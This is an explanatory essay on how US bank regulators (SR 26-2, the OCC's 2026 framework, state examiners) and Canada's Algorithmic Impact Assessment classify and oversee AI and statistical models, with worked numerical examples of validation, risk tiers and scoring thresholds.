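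Validation suffers most in assessing conceptual soundness. A validator can review the bank's instructions to the model and its reasons for choosing that model, but has no explicit number, such as 0.8, to question. Published research explains how developers train language models in general, but not why a missed payment doesn't count against one applicant yet leads this model to reject another. Even Anthropic's researchers could explain only some of their own model's answers, and a bank usually has far less access to the model it uses.

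The validator can use experiments to recover part of what the formula used to show. For example, the validator can run the same application with no missed payments, then one, two and three, to see whether the model responds sensibly. But a scorecard with two inputs has only two effects to check, whereas an application written in ordinary language could influence the model through the applicant's spelling, street name or choice of words.

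Monitoring faces a different problem because a supplier's language model can change without notice and give different results between runs. A scorecard changes only when the bank changes it and always gives the same applicant the same score. If a language model approves an application in seven runs out of ten, whether the applicant gets the loan depends partly on chance. The bank can rerun a fixed set of past applications every week and watch for a jump in approvals, though this would not identify the cause.

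Outcomes analysis works best, at least for loans, because borrowers still repay or default whatever kind of model approved them. An answer of "approve" gives no predicted default rate to compare with the results, but the bank can ask the model to state a default risk and check it against later defaults. If loans that the model rates at 5% default at 12%, the model has understated their risk by seven percentage points. However, defaults can take years to appear, and by then the supplier may have withdrawn the model.

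Other uses, such as writing e-mails or summaries of customer complaints, have no such outcome. A summary can be misleading without any later event to prove it, so the bank has to pay people to grade the output. These graders disagree over what counts as an error, which also makes clinical notes hard to validate.

Challengers inside the bank also have less influence over the model than they had over the scorecard. They could insist that the scorecard's developers change the 0.8. With the model, they can insist on different instructions, a human check or a different supplier, but they cannot make the supplier retrain it. The bank can still refuse to use the model, and that may be its most effective power.

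### The replacement of April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April. The OCC and the FDIC issued the same guidance that day. It keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but places more emphasis on matching effort to risk.

A bank following it would first consider a model's inherent risk, which grows with complexity, poor data and the number of important assumptions. The bank would then assess *materiality*, which combines exposure (how much business depends on the output) with purpose (how important the task is). A score that decides who gets a mortgage from a $40 billion portfolio has high exposure and an important purpose, so it warrants rigorous checks. For a model that predicts when cash machines will need refilling, the bank might do little more than record that it exists and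 watch for changes. These levels of scrutiny work as tiers, although they aren't called that, and each bank sets its own boundaries between them.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The consultancy Management Solutions (2026) points out that the 2011 text stated no such threshold. The guidance is also relevant to smaller banks with significant exposure to model risk.

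The guidance is also explicitly non-binding, and the agencies promised that a bank's failure to follow it would not lead to supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) words this slightly differently, ruling out criticism for non-compliance "alone". Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. Banks therefore have a reason to validate their models well, but an examiner who finds a thin validation file has to connect it to such a violation or practice before acting.

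In 2011, model risk meant the potential for "adverse consequences", including damage to a bank's reputation, but the 2026 definition covers only "adverse financial consequences". This matters for the lender's applicants because a skew in approvals by religion may cost the bank nothing for years, and so might hardly count as model risk until somebody sues. Laws against discrimination still apply, but a bank that looks only for financial losses is less likely to find the skew.

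### What the exclusion removes

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions, such as sending payments) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, including opaque ones. The agencies added that a bank's existing risk management should guide its controls for anything the guidance excludes.

The guidance therefore applies if the bank predicts defaults with a neural network that outputs only a number, but not if it uses a language model for the same decision. This boundary is odd because the applicants and the possible harm are the same, and the language model is harder to validate.

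The exclusion also removes advice that especially suits generative models. SR 26-2 recommends assessing risk in aggregate, since models that share data, assumptions or methods may fail together. If a bank's loan desk, call centre and fraud team all use one supplier's language model, one bad update could disrupt all three.

For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, SR 26-2 also accepts "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models. Neither fully replaces an understanding of the design, but comparison could work well for the lender. The lender could run the old scorecard alongside the language model and have an underwriter examine every application where their results differ.

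The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, also withdrew several older documents, including the agency's 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on safety and compliance. An OCC examiner reviewing a language model that makes loan decisions therefore no longer has either the general guidance or the older advice on credit scores.

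In the same bulletin, the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". Such a request gathers views from banks and the public but sets no rules. In May, the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) described an OCC report on risks to banks as a sign that guidance was coming. The OCC report warned that AI was making fraud and cyberattacks easier.

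### A framework for examiners

The OCC issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026, in a bulletin titled *Super Intelligence* (2026). The president had ordered federal agencies to use that term for what they previously called AI. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of an AI system, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

The framework has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars. Human controls and cybersecurity each appear under two.

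| Pillar | What an examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is unfit | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human controls, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | Governance, human controls, performance monitoring, reporting |
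| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and recovers | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls work | Testing, documentation, supplier risk, internal audit |

Model risk management is one of the sixteen, so ideas from the April guidance reappear in a weaker form. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), certain model risk management principles "may be instructive". A bank may adapt them to how often a system changes, how much its answers vary and how far it relies on a supplier, all of which make a language model harder to monitor.

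The framework sets no enforceable standards. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Banks will probably study it anyway, because it shows what an examiner may ask.

### The payment agent and the drafting tool

The OCC suggests that a bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, the transfer of agency (how far the system acts on its own) and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

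Suppose the agent pays any invoice under $5,000 from an approved supplier. A thief gets into the bank's records and changes one supplier's account number. The agent pays 40 invoices of $4,000 each, and the bank loses $160,000 before anyone arrives at work. Meanwhile, the drafting tool invents a sales figure in a memo, and a manager notices and deletes it.

| | Payment agent | Drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
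| Consequence of one failure | Money leaves the bank | A bad draft |
| Transfer of agency | Acts without asking | Only proposes text |
| Human oversight | None until morning | A manager reads each draft |
| Reversible? | Often not | Usually |
| Can anyone explain its behaviour? | Yes, completely | Only in small part |

The agent belongs in a higher tier on every line except the last. The OCC's framework defines tiers and gives an illustrative method for sorting uses into them, but banks may classify uses differently. In any sensible scheme, the agent would need payment limits, alerts for unusual patterns and someone able to stop it at night.

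The April guidance covers neither system, because the drafting tool is generative and the payment agent is agentic. SR 26-2 separately excludes deterministic rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The comparison shows an advantage of the OCC's approach, which directs attention to a system that can lose a lot of money even though it has no complicated model to validate.

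However, the classification depends on an accurate description of how people use the tool. If the credit committee starts relying on the drafting tool's memos to decide on $50 million loans, an invented sales figure could cost far more than 40 fraudulent invoices, even though the tool still only proposes text. A bank should therefore reconsider the tier when a document's readers change, even if the software stays the same.

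The bank also needs to assess human oversight carefully. It could require a clerk to approve each payment, which would formally reduce the transfer of agency. But if the clerk approves 400 invoices an hour, the agent keeps almost as much control as before. Before moving the agent to a lower tier, the bank could test whether the clerk catches false invoices in a simulation, as a hospital could test doctors who review AI-drafted notes.

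### Where explainability still counts

Explainability is still one of the factors a bank may consider when classifying a use. Morrison Foerster lists it alongside the consequence and reversibility of a decision, the sensitivity of the data, the system's permissions and several others. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, opacity does not affect a system's tier.

It makes sense to count explainability as one factor among many. Opacity does not make a single wrong decision more harmful, but it can make a fault last longer:

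harm from a fault = harm per day × (days until someone notices + days until someone fixes it)

Suppose a fault wrongly rejects ten good applicants a day. If the model is a readable scorecard, the bank might take 30 days to notice the fault and two to fix it, by which time it would have wrongly rejected 320 applicants. If the model is opaque, the bank might take 90 days to notice and 60 more to find a repair that works, and the total would be 1,500. These figures are invented, but Anthropic and OpenAI took weeks to trace some faults in their own products, and a bank would have less information.

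The formula also shows that explainability matters little when the bank can undo every error cheaply or switch at once to a reliable backup, because a slow diagnosis then does less damage. This gives the bank a good reason to keep the old scorecard working as a backup.

Opacity also makes it harder for banks to obey the law. Morrison Foerster notes the OCC's view that complexity, opacity and speed may make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a violation, while the bank's legal duties stay the same. American lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons, and the reasons a language model gives may be false. Placing the model in a lower tier would not excuse the lender for sending an applicant misleading reasons.

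### How much to trust a judgement

Tiers set by judgement can cover uses that nobody put on a list. For example, an examiner can look into a new kind of payment agent without waiting for a law to be amended. The drawback is that two reasonable people may put the same system in different tiers.

The OCC could measure this by giving several examiners the same 50 descriptions and comparing their answers. Simple agreement would be misleading if most uses are low-risk. Two examiners who each assign 80% of uses to the low tier at random would still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, counts only agreement beyond chance:

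kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the examiners agreed on 84% of the cases, kappa would be (0.84 − 0.68)/0.32, or 0.5. That is half of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is not very good if the tier determines how much testing a loan system gets.

Finance has already lost money by relying on categories that were too broad. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes how, in the early 2000s, the market and regulators treated everything with the top credit rating, AAA, as similarly safe, including both ordinary corporate debt and complicated securities built from risky mortgages. This was convenient for banks, investors and regulators. A bank could make a similar mistake by putting every chatbot in one "customer service" tier, whether it gives branch opening times or advises people who cannot pay their mortgages.

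Banks also have an incentive to put models in lower tiers, because higher tiers cost more. Examiners are the main check on this, but they have less room to object than they used to. Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that the two agencies directed examiners in August to focus on material financial risks. This could help examiners ignore trivial paperwork, but it could also lead them to pass over a model that harms customers without threatening the bank's finances.

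In October, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat called for regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senator warned that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of AI-enabled risks. This concern is strongest for generative models, because examiners will often have only weak early signs of a fault, such as an unexplained shift in approvals, and a high threshold for criticism encourages them to wait until the losses are clear.

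### Smaller banks and state examiners

The OCC's framework is for its own examiners, but state agencies supervise most American banks, about 79% according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026 the agencies' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), published questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use when they inspect AI.

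These are mostly small banks. CSBS's *Annual Report 2025* counts 3,472 of them, with about $8.38 trillion in assets, or a third of the industry's total. They average $2.4 billion in assets, less than a tenth of the $30 billion mark in the April guidance. For a typical state bank, the playbook may therefore be more useful than SR 26-2, even for models that SR 26-2 covers.

Small banks usually buy their models. SR 26-2 recommends that banks understand a purchased model's design and development data, but acknowledges that the seller may withhold some of this information. Getting it is already difficult for a credit-scoring model. It is harder for a large language model, because the supplier may refuse to describe the training data to anyone and a bank with 50 employees has little bargaining power.

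In September, four federal agencies proposed new guidance on outside suppliers to replace their 2023 version, which they considered too detailed. A bank would remain liable for what its suppliers do when they perform regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). That liability gives the bank a strong reason to choose suppliers carefully, but no information about them. A duty like the EU's new one, which requires some suppliers to provide technical access, would help a small American bank more than restating its responsibility.

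Small banks that use the same loan assistant could share one set of paired applications to check it for bias. Each bank would still have to test the assistant with its own instructions and customers' documents, since these can change how it behaves.

### What a falling error rate leaves unexplained

Even a bank that tests a generative system carefully can misread the results. Suppose a bank's assistant answers customers' questions about fees. The bank asks it 1,000 questions whose answers are in the fee schedule, and the assistant invents 50 answers. The bank then adds a search tool that finds the relevant page and shows it to the model, and the number of invented answers falls to 20.

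Reading thousands of answers is slow, so the bank may have a second language model grade them. Say that this grader catches 80% of invented answers but also flags 5% of good ones. It would report about 88 invented answers before the change and 65 after, a fall of only a quarter, when the true number had fallen by 60%. The bank can correct for this if people check a sample of the grader's work:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (share caught − false-alarm rate)

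For the improved assistant, this gives (0.065 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 2%.

An average of 2% can still hide a serious fault. If 100 of the questions concern overdrafts and 12 of the 20 invented answers are among them, customers who ask about overdrafts get an invented answer 12% of the time. These customers may also be the least able to afford a surprise fee. The OCC's framework suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm.

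The fall in errors also does not explain the errors that remain. As with an AI scribe, the bank can find out which step failed if it keeps the evidence, which in this case is the page the search tool found for each answer. If that page gave the correct fee and the model wrote a different one, the bank can try new instructions or another model, but it will probably never learn why the first model made the error.

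### Prudent delay or a gap

There were good reasons for the agencies to wait. The previous guidance lasted fifteen years, but detailed rules written in early 2026 for language models could have been out of date within months. Strict standards for conceptual soundness would also have left banks to choose between giving up useful tools and writing long documents to explain models that nobody can fully explain.

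Despite the exclusion, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI governance, suppliers and "kill switches" in routine examinations by the middle of the year, according to Tolomia (2026) in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*. The OCC produced its framework less than seven months after the exclusion and intends to update it regularly, which suits this technology better than one revision every fifteen years.

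On the other reading, the agencies withdrew their most specific advice from the systems that are hardest to check. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, argues that every part of a bank's governance, from procurement to internal audit, now has to make up for the missing advice. It asks whether a bank could immediately name the one person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes. Many banks would probably struggle, and a responsibility shared by every department can easily be neglected by all of them.

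The case for delay is convincing for detailed methods but weak for the general principles. A bank can write down what a system is for, have independent people criticise it, and notice that three departments depend on the same model before the technology is settled. The agencies could have applied those parts of SR 26-2 to generative AI in April and left open only the question of conceptual soundness, which nobody can yet answer well.

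## Canada's federal government: tiers set by a questionnaire score

Before a Canadian federal department uses software to make or support an administrative decision, such as whether to grant a benefit or a permit, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The total points from its answers put the system in one of four impact levels, and the level determines many of the department's duties. Adding up points is meant to avoid the inconsistency that can arise when two bank examiners weigh the same system's risks differently and put it in different tiers.

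The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, requires the questionnaire. The Board is a committee of ministers that oversees government administration. The senior official responsible for a programme, usually an assistant deputy minister, has to complete and publish the assessment. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide updated in May 2026, departments should complete the assessment when they start designing a system and again before they use it. They also have to update it when the system's functions or scope change.

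### How the points add up

The questionnaire has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, and 41 mitigation questions, worth up to 77. The mitigation questions cover consultation and safeguards, such as audit trails, privacy measures and ways to challenge a decision.

Suppose a department wants a language model to read disability benefit claims and draft a recommendation to approve or refuse each one. An officer then makes the decision. The table uses the real maximums and invented points for the tool.

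| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Benefits tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 11 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 7 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 26 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 88 |

The total is the raw score. If the department earns less than 80% of the available mitigation points, the raw score stands. If it earns 80% or more, it can deduct 15%:

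final score = 0.85 × raw score

The level depends on the final score as a percentage of the maximum. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV from 76% up. Without the deduction, the benefits tool scores 88/169, or 52%, which puts it in Level III.

Questions about data can add slightly more points than questions about impact. A system that combines sensitive records from several databases can therefore score higher than one that uses less data but could do more harm.

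### How a few points change the level

One impact question asks whether the system will make decisions or assessments that require judgement or discretion. The department could answer yes, because the model weighs medical evidence, or no, because the officer decides. A yes was worth four points in Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for an AI assistant used by staff who resolve federal pay problems, but that assessment used an earlier version of the questionnaire. If a yes is still worth four points, answering no would reduce the benefits tool's score to 84, or 49.7%, and move it to Level II.

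Mitigation can have the same effect. The deduction requires 80% of the 77 mitigation points, or 61.6, so a department with 60 points gets none of it and one with 62 gets all of it. With 62 points, the benefits tool's score would fall from 88 to 74.8, which is 44% of the maximum and again Level II. The department could gain the two extra points by letting officers override the system, which was worth two points in Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, an assessment of a tool for employment insurance. Adding this human safeguard would move the tool to a level where the Directive does not require a person to make the final decision.

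Giving credit for safeguards is reasonable, but a deduction that grew with each mitigation point would avoid this cliff. The current rule also rewards departments unevenly. A tool with 105 raw points would stay in Level III with or without the deduction, so its department has less reason to pursue the last few mitigation points.

The score is also less precise than it appears. The same answers always give the same score, but departments have to use judgement to choose them. Suppose two careful teams could disagree about 12 of the 65 risk answers, and that each disagreement independently moves the total up or down by two points. The standard deviation is then 2 × √12, or about 7 points, so most teams would score the benefits tool between 74 and 102, or 44% to 60%, a range that spans the cut-off. However, an outsider can see which answer produced the level and dispute it, which is an advantage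 over a bank's classification.

Departments also have an incentive to know less, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells teams to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it can understate the risk when the question is about risk, and a department that buys an opaque model may not know the answers to many risk questions. The highest score would be a safer default for these. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) helps a little by offering "unsure" as an answer on whether the training data is biased, and asking the department to explain why.

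A team can also see how each answer affects the level before it commits to anything. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page hosts an earlier version of the questionnaire, which people can run as often as they like, and their answers stay in their browser. This helps teams decide which safeguards to build, but it equally helps teams look for the answer that gets them out of Level III.

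### What opacity costs in points

The questionnaire covers both kinds of opacity, with one question on whether the algorithm will be a trade secret and the next on whether the process will be difficult to interpret or explain. The EU AI Act has no equivalent.

The two opacity questions can add at most 9% of the maximum score. The current guide gives a maximum for each area, not for each answer, and 9% is the share for the whole algorithm area, which carries 15 points. The two questions probably add much less, because the area has seven others, including whether the system keeps learning in use and whether it considers protected characteristics such as race. Opacity alone could never lift a system out of Level I, but it could matter near a cut-off. If the two answers are worth at least four points together, answering no to both would move the benefits tool to Level II.

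A bigger problem is that the questionnaire adds the points together. According to the Government of Canada's notes on the questionnaire's code, every answer has a fixed weight, so opacity adds the same number of points whether the system handles fishing licences or disability payments. But opacity slows diagnosis, which does far more harm when each day of a fault leaves disabled people without income. A better formula would give opacity more weight as the impact score rises.

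Departments may also answer these questions in their own favour. The employment insurance tool uses a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees. A person can read one tree, but following hundreds is much harder, and specialists commonly treat random forests as opaque. The department answered that the process would not be difficult to interpret or explain, which added no points to the tool's score. Public Services and Procurement Canada gave the same answer for its pay assistant, although it listed content generation among the assistant's capabilities. It noted that the assistant shows staff the steps behind each recommendation. If a language model writes those steps, they may not be the ones it followed.

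A related mitigation question asks whether the system can produce reasons for its decisions when required. The employment insurance department answered no and got no credit. A fluent language model could even earn credit here, because it can always produce reasons, whether or not they are true.

The 2025 wording also includes a question about whether a model is "generative", but its examples are linear discriminant analysis and naïve Bayes, which are old statistical methods for sorting things into categories. Statisticians call these methods generative in a different sense. A department with a chatbot might well tick the box anyway, so readers could not tell from the answer whether the system writes text.

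The Directive is stricter about access. Departments that use proprietary software must keep the right to access and test it for audits, investigations and court cases, and to let outside experts do the same. The 2023 text also required the supplier to give the department every released version. A company that sells a language model as an online service will rarely hand over its weights, so a department may have to choose between a weaker model it can keep a copy of and a stronger one it can only use online.

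### Which duties rise with the level

The Secretariat proposed a new schedule of duties in its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), part of the Directive's fourth review. The table lists the main proposed duties.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring | Required | Same | Same | Same |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
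| Explanation | General account of the system, published | Also individual reasons for each refusal | Same as II | Same as II |
| Final decision by a person | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | Basic, by role | Same as I | Technical and recurring | Same as III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

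The seniority of the required approver rises fairly steadily across the levels, from a senior official to a committee of ministers. Training requirements used to rise even more steadily. The 2023 version of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required no training at Level I and documentation at Level II, added courses at Level III, and at Level IV made the courses recurring and required proof that staff had completed them. The proposal reduced these four steps to two, but extended basic training to Level I.

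At 84 points, the rule on human decisions would allow the department to let the benefits tool refuse claims by itself, with people involved only in quality checks and overrides, but at 88 points an officer has to make every final decision. If the department removed the officer, it would have to redo the assessment, and full automation might raise the score again. Like the EU AI Act, the schedule sets no minimum share of errors that officers must catch.

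The duty to explain increases sharply at an earlier point, between Levels I and II. From Level II, the department must give a refused claimant the principal factors behind the system's output, "such as a description of the decision tree, scoring or weights". A department can easily do this for a scorecard. A language model has no single weight for a doctor's letter, so the department would have to rerun the claim without the letter and report whether the recommendation changed.

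Every department has to test its system for accuracy and bias before use and monitor the results afterwards, but the schedule requires no more of this at Level IV than at Level I. At either level, a department could stop after 300 tests without a failure, which still leaves open a failure rate of 1%. That rate may be acceptable for routing forms and far too high for deciding who can enter the country. Peer reviewers can ask for more tests, but the scheme already scores risk numerically, so it could also set a minimum amount of evidence for each level. This would be the most valuable change for opaque models, because testing is the main source of evidence about them.

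### Generative tools on officials' desks

The Directive covers systems that make decisions and, under the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, any system that gives an officer a score, recommendation or summary during the decision process. The guide expressly includes generative AI. For example, the Directive applies when an officer uses a chatbot to summarise a client's file before deciding on eligibility, but not when the officer uses it to summarise a news article. This boundary is clearer than the EU AI Act's exemption for preparatory work.

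Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a tool of this kind, which summarises the medical and service records in veterans' disability claims and links to the original documents. Staff make every decision, but a veteran could still lose a benefit because the summary left out one page of a long file, so the department rightly had to assess the tool and publish the result.

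This rule is harder to apply to general-purpose tools. Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* describes CANChat, an in-house chatbot that helps staff with drafting and editing. Drafting documents is normally out of scope. As with the lender's office assistant, the use comes into scope if a benefits officer pastes in claims and asks which to refuse, but nobody will fill in the questionnaire unless someone notices that the use has changed.

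Several other things fall outside the Directive:

- the Canada Revenue Agency, which its own founding law exempts, and the Canadian Armed Forces;
- systems from before April 2020, unless the department has significantly modified them;
- national security systems, though the Secretariat asks departments to comply as far as they safely can;
- research and tests that do not affect real clients;
- software that only applies clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age.

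The first exclusion is large, because the tax agency makes decisions about nearly every working adult in the country. The scope is otherwise broad and covers about 97 institutions. It includes pilots whose outputs affect even a few real clients.

The Secretariat does not count retraining as a significant modification if the system's capabilities and functioning stay much the same. This is sensible for a small model that a department retrains itself, but less reassuring for a rented language model, which the supplier may change without notice.

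### What published assessments reveal

Departments publish their assessments on the government's open data portal. Recent examples cover study permit extensions, veterans' benefits and a virtual assistant for pay staff. The two assessments with itemised scores discussed above, for employment insurance and pay, used an earlier questionnaire with fewer questions, so their totals cannot be compared with the current maximum of 169. Two assessments are too few to show how systems are spread across the levels, but they are useful for understanding how departments score themselves.

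The employment insurance tool helps with a backlog of requests to recalculate old claims, about 300,000 of which arrive each year. It predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change a person's benefit, so that the department can close the claims where nothing would change. It scored 30 points, 18 of them from data questions, which put it in Level I. The department rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", and wrote that the model correctly identifies claims with no change 90% of the time.

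That figure is ambiguous. If it means one in ten of the claims the model marks "no change" should have changed, closing 100,000 of them would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit. If it means the model finds 90% of the claims that need no change, it doesn't show how many underpaid people the model misses. The department makes random manual checks and recalculates a claim if the person asks about it, but someone who doesn't know they are owed money may not ask.

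The two departments also seem to have applied different standards when answering whether their clients were "particularly vulnerable". The department handling unemployed people's benefits answered no, which scored zero points, while the department handling civil servants' pay answered yes, which scored three. Each answer may be defensible alone, but together they suggest that the score depended as much on the attitude of the person answering as on the risk. In the 2025 version, departments instead answer whether the programme serves groups that face discrimination or disadvantage, which is somewhat easier to check.

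The employment insurance assessment also appears to contradict itself. It includes four risk points because the tool connects to other IT systems, but also a mitigation point because the tool works in a closed system with no such connections. An expert reviewer might have caught this, but Level I systems do not need peer review, so a department that scores its system too low can also avoid the check most likely to find the mistake.

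The pay assistant scored 54, reduced to 46 by mitigation points, which placed it in Level II. The department justified several low impact ratings on the grounds that the tool had been tested on invented data. Those ratings are accurate for a prototype but much less informative about a tool that will affect real salaries, so the second assessment, before real use, matters more.

People outside the Secretariat raised similar concerns during the third review of the Directive. The Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM* records that they asked for stronger oversight, better assessments that are easier to find, and a public register of automated systems. They also wanted the government to examine whether the existing requirements worked.

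The government has acted on several of these requests. It has created a public AI register, and the Secretariat has written guidance to make answers more consistent. The Secretariat's draft for peer reviewers, *Complete the review checklist*, has them check whether the documents support the answers and whether any discrepancy points to a different level. The 2024 proposal would have the experts review the questionnaire as well as the system, and require departments to record complaints and each time an officer overrides the system. These are good changes, but the peer review changes apply only from Level II up. Reviewing a random sample of Level I assessments would be an easy way to find systems that departments have wrongly placed there.

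The government also has to consider the burden on departments. The Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparency, reports that the Treasury Board has been adapting the questionnaire to generative AI and giving low-impact systems more flexibility "in order to encourage compliance". If the questionnaire is too demanding, some departments may not complete it, and a rough public assessment is better than none. But the added flexibility makes it even more important for someone to check that systems rated low-impact really are.

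### One high-impact category in the United States

The US government uses a simpler scheme for its own AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21, which has a single category, "high-impact AI". It covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must follow minimum practices for these systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment and continued monitoring, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Agencies also need a plan to discontinue a system that does not perform well enough.

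The American rules have one cut-off and Canada's have three, so fewer systems sit near a boundary under the American rules, but more depends on which side they fall. An American agency with the benefits tool would have to decide whether a draft recommendation is a "principal basis" for the officer's decision. It surely is if officers accept nearly every draft, regardless of their job description, so the agency could measure how often they depart from the drafts. In Canada the tool would be in scope either way, and the argument would be about its level.

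The memorandum also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a minimum practice for a particular system after explaining in writing why following it would increase risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work. Using a waiver is more candid than adjusting a questionnaire answer, because it requires admitting that the system is high-impact and that the agency is skipping a safeguard. Waivers also leave the decision with the agency that wants to use the system, much as self-assessment does in Canada and for most listed uses in the EU.

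Agencies have reported on how they apply the memorandum. The US Treasury's *Treasury Compliance Plan* describes an inventory of AI uses, which staff in each bureau identify and assess for risk. Officials document the high-impact uses, with plans for managing and reducing their risks. This is a necessary start because it establishes who is responsible. To judge whether the practices work, the public would also need to know how many systems failed their tests, how many received waivers and how many the agency shut down.
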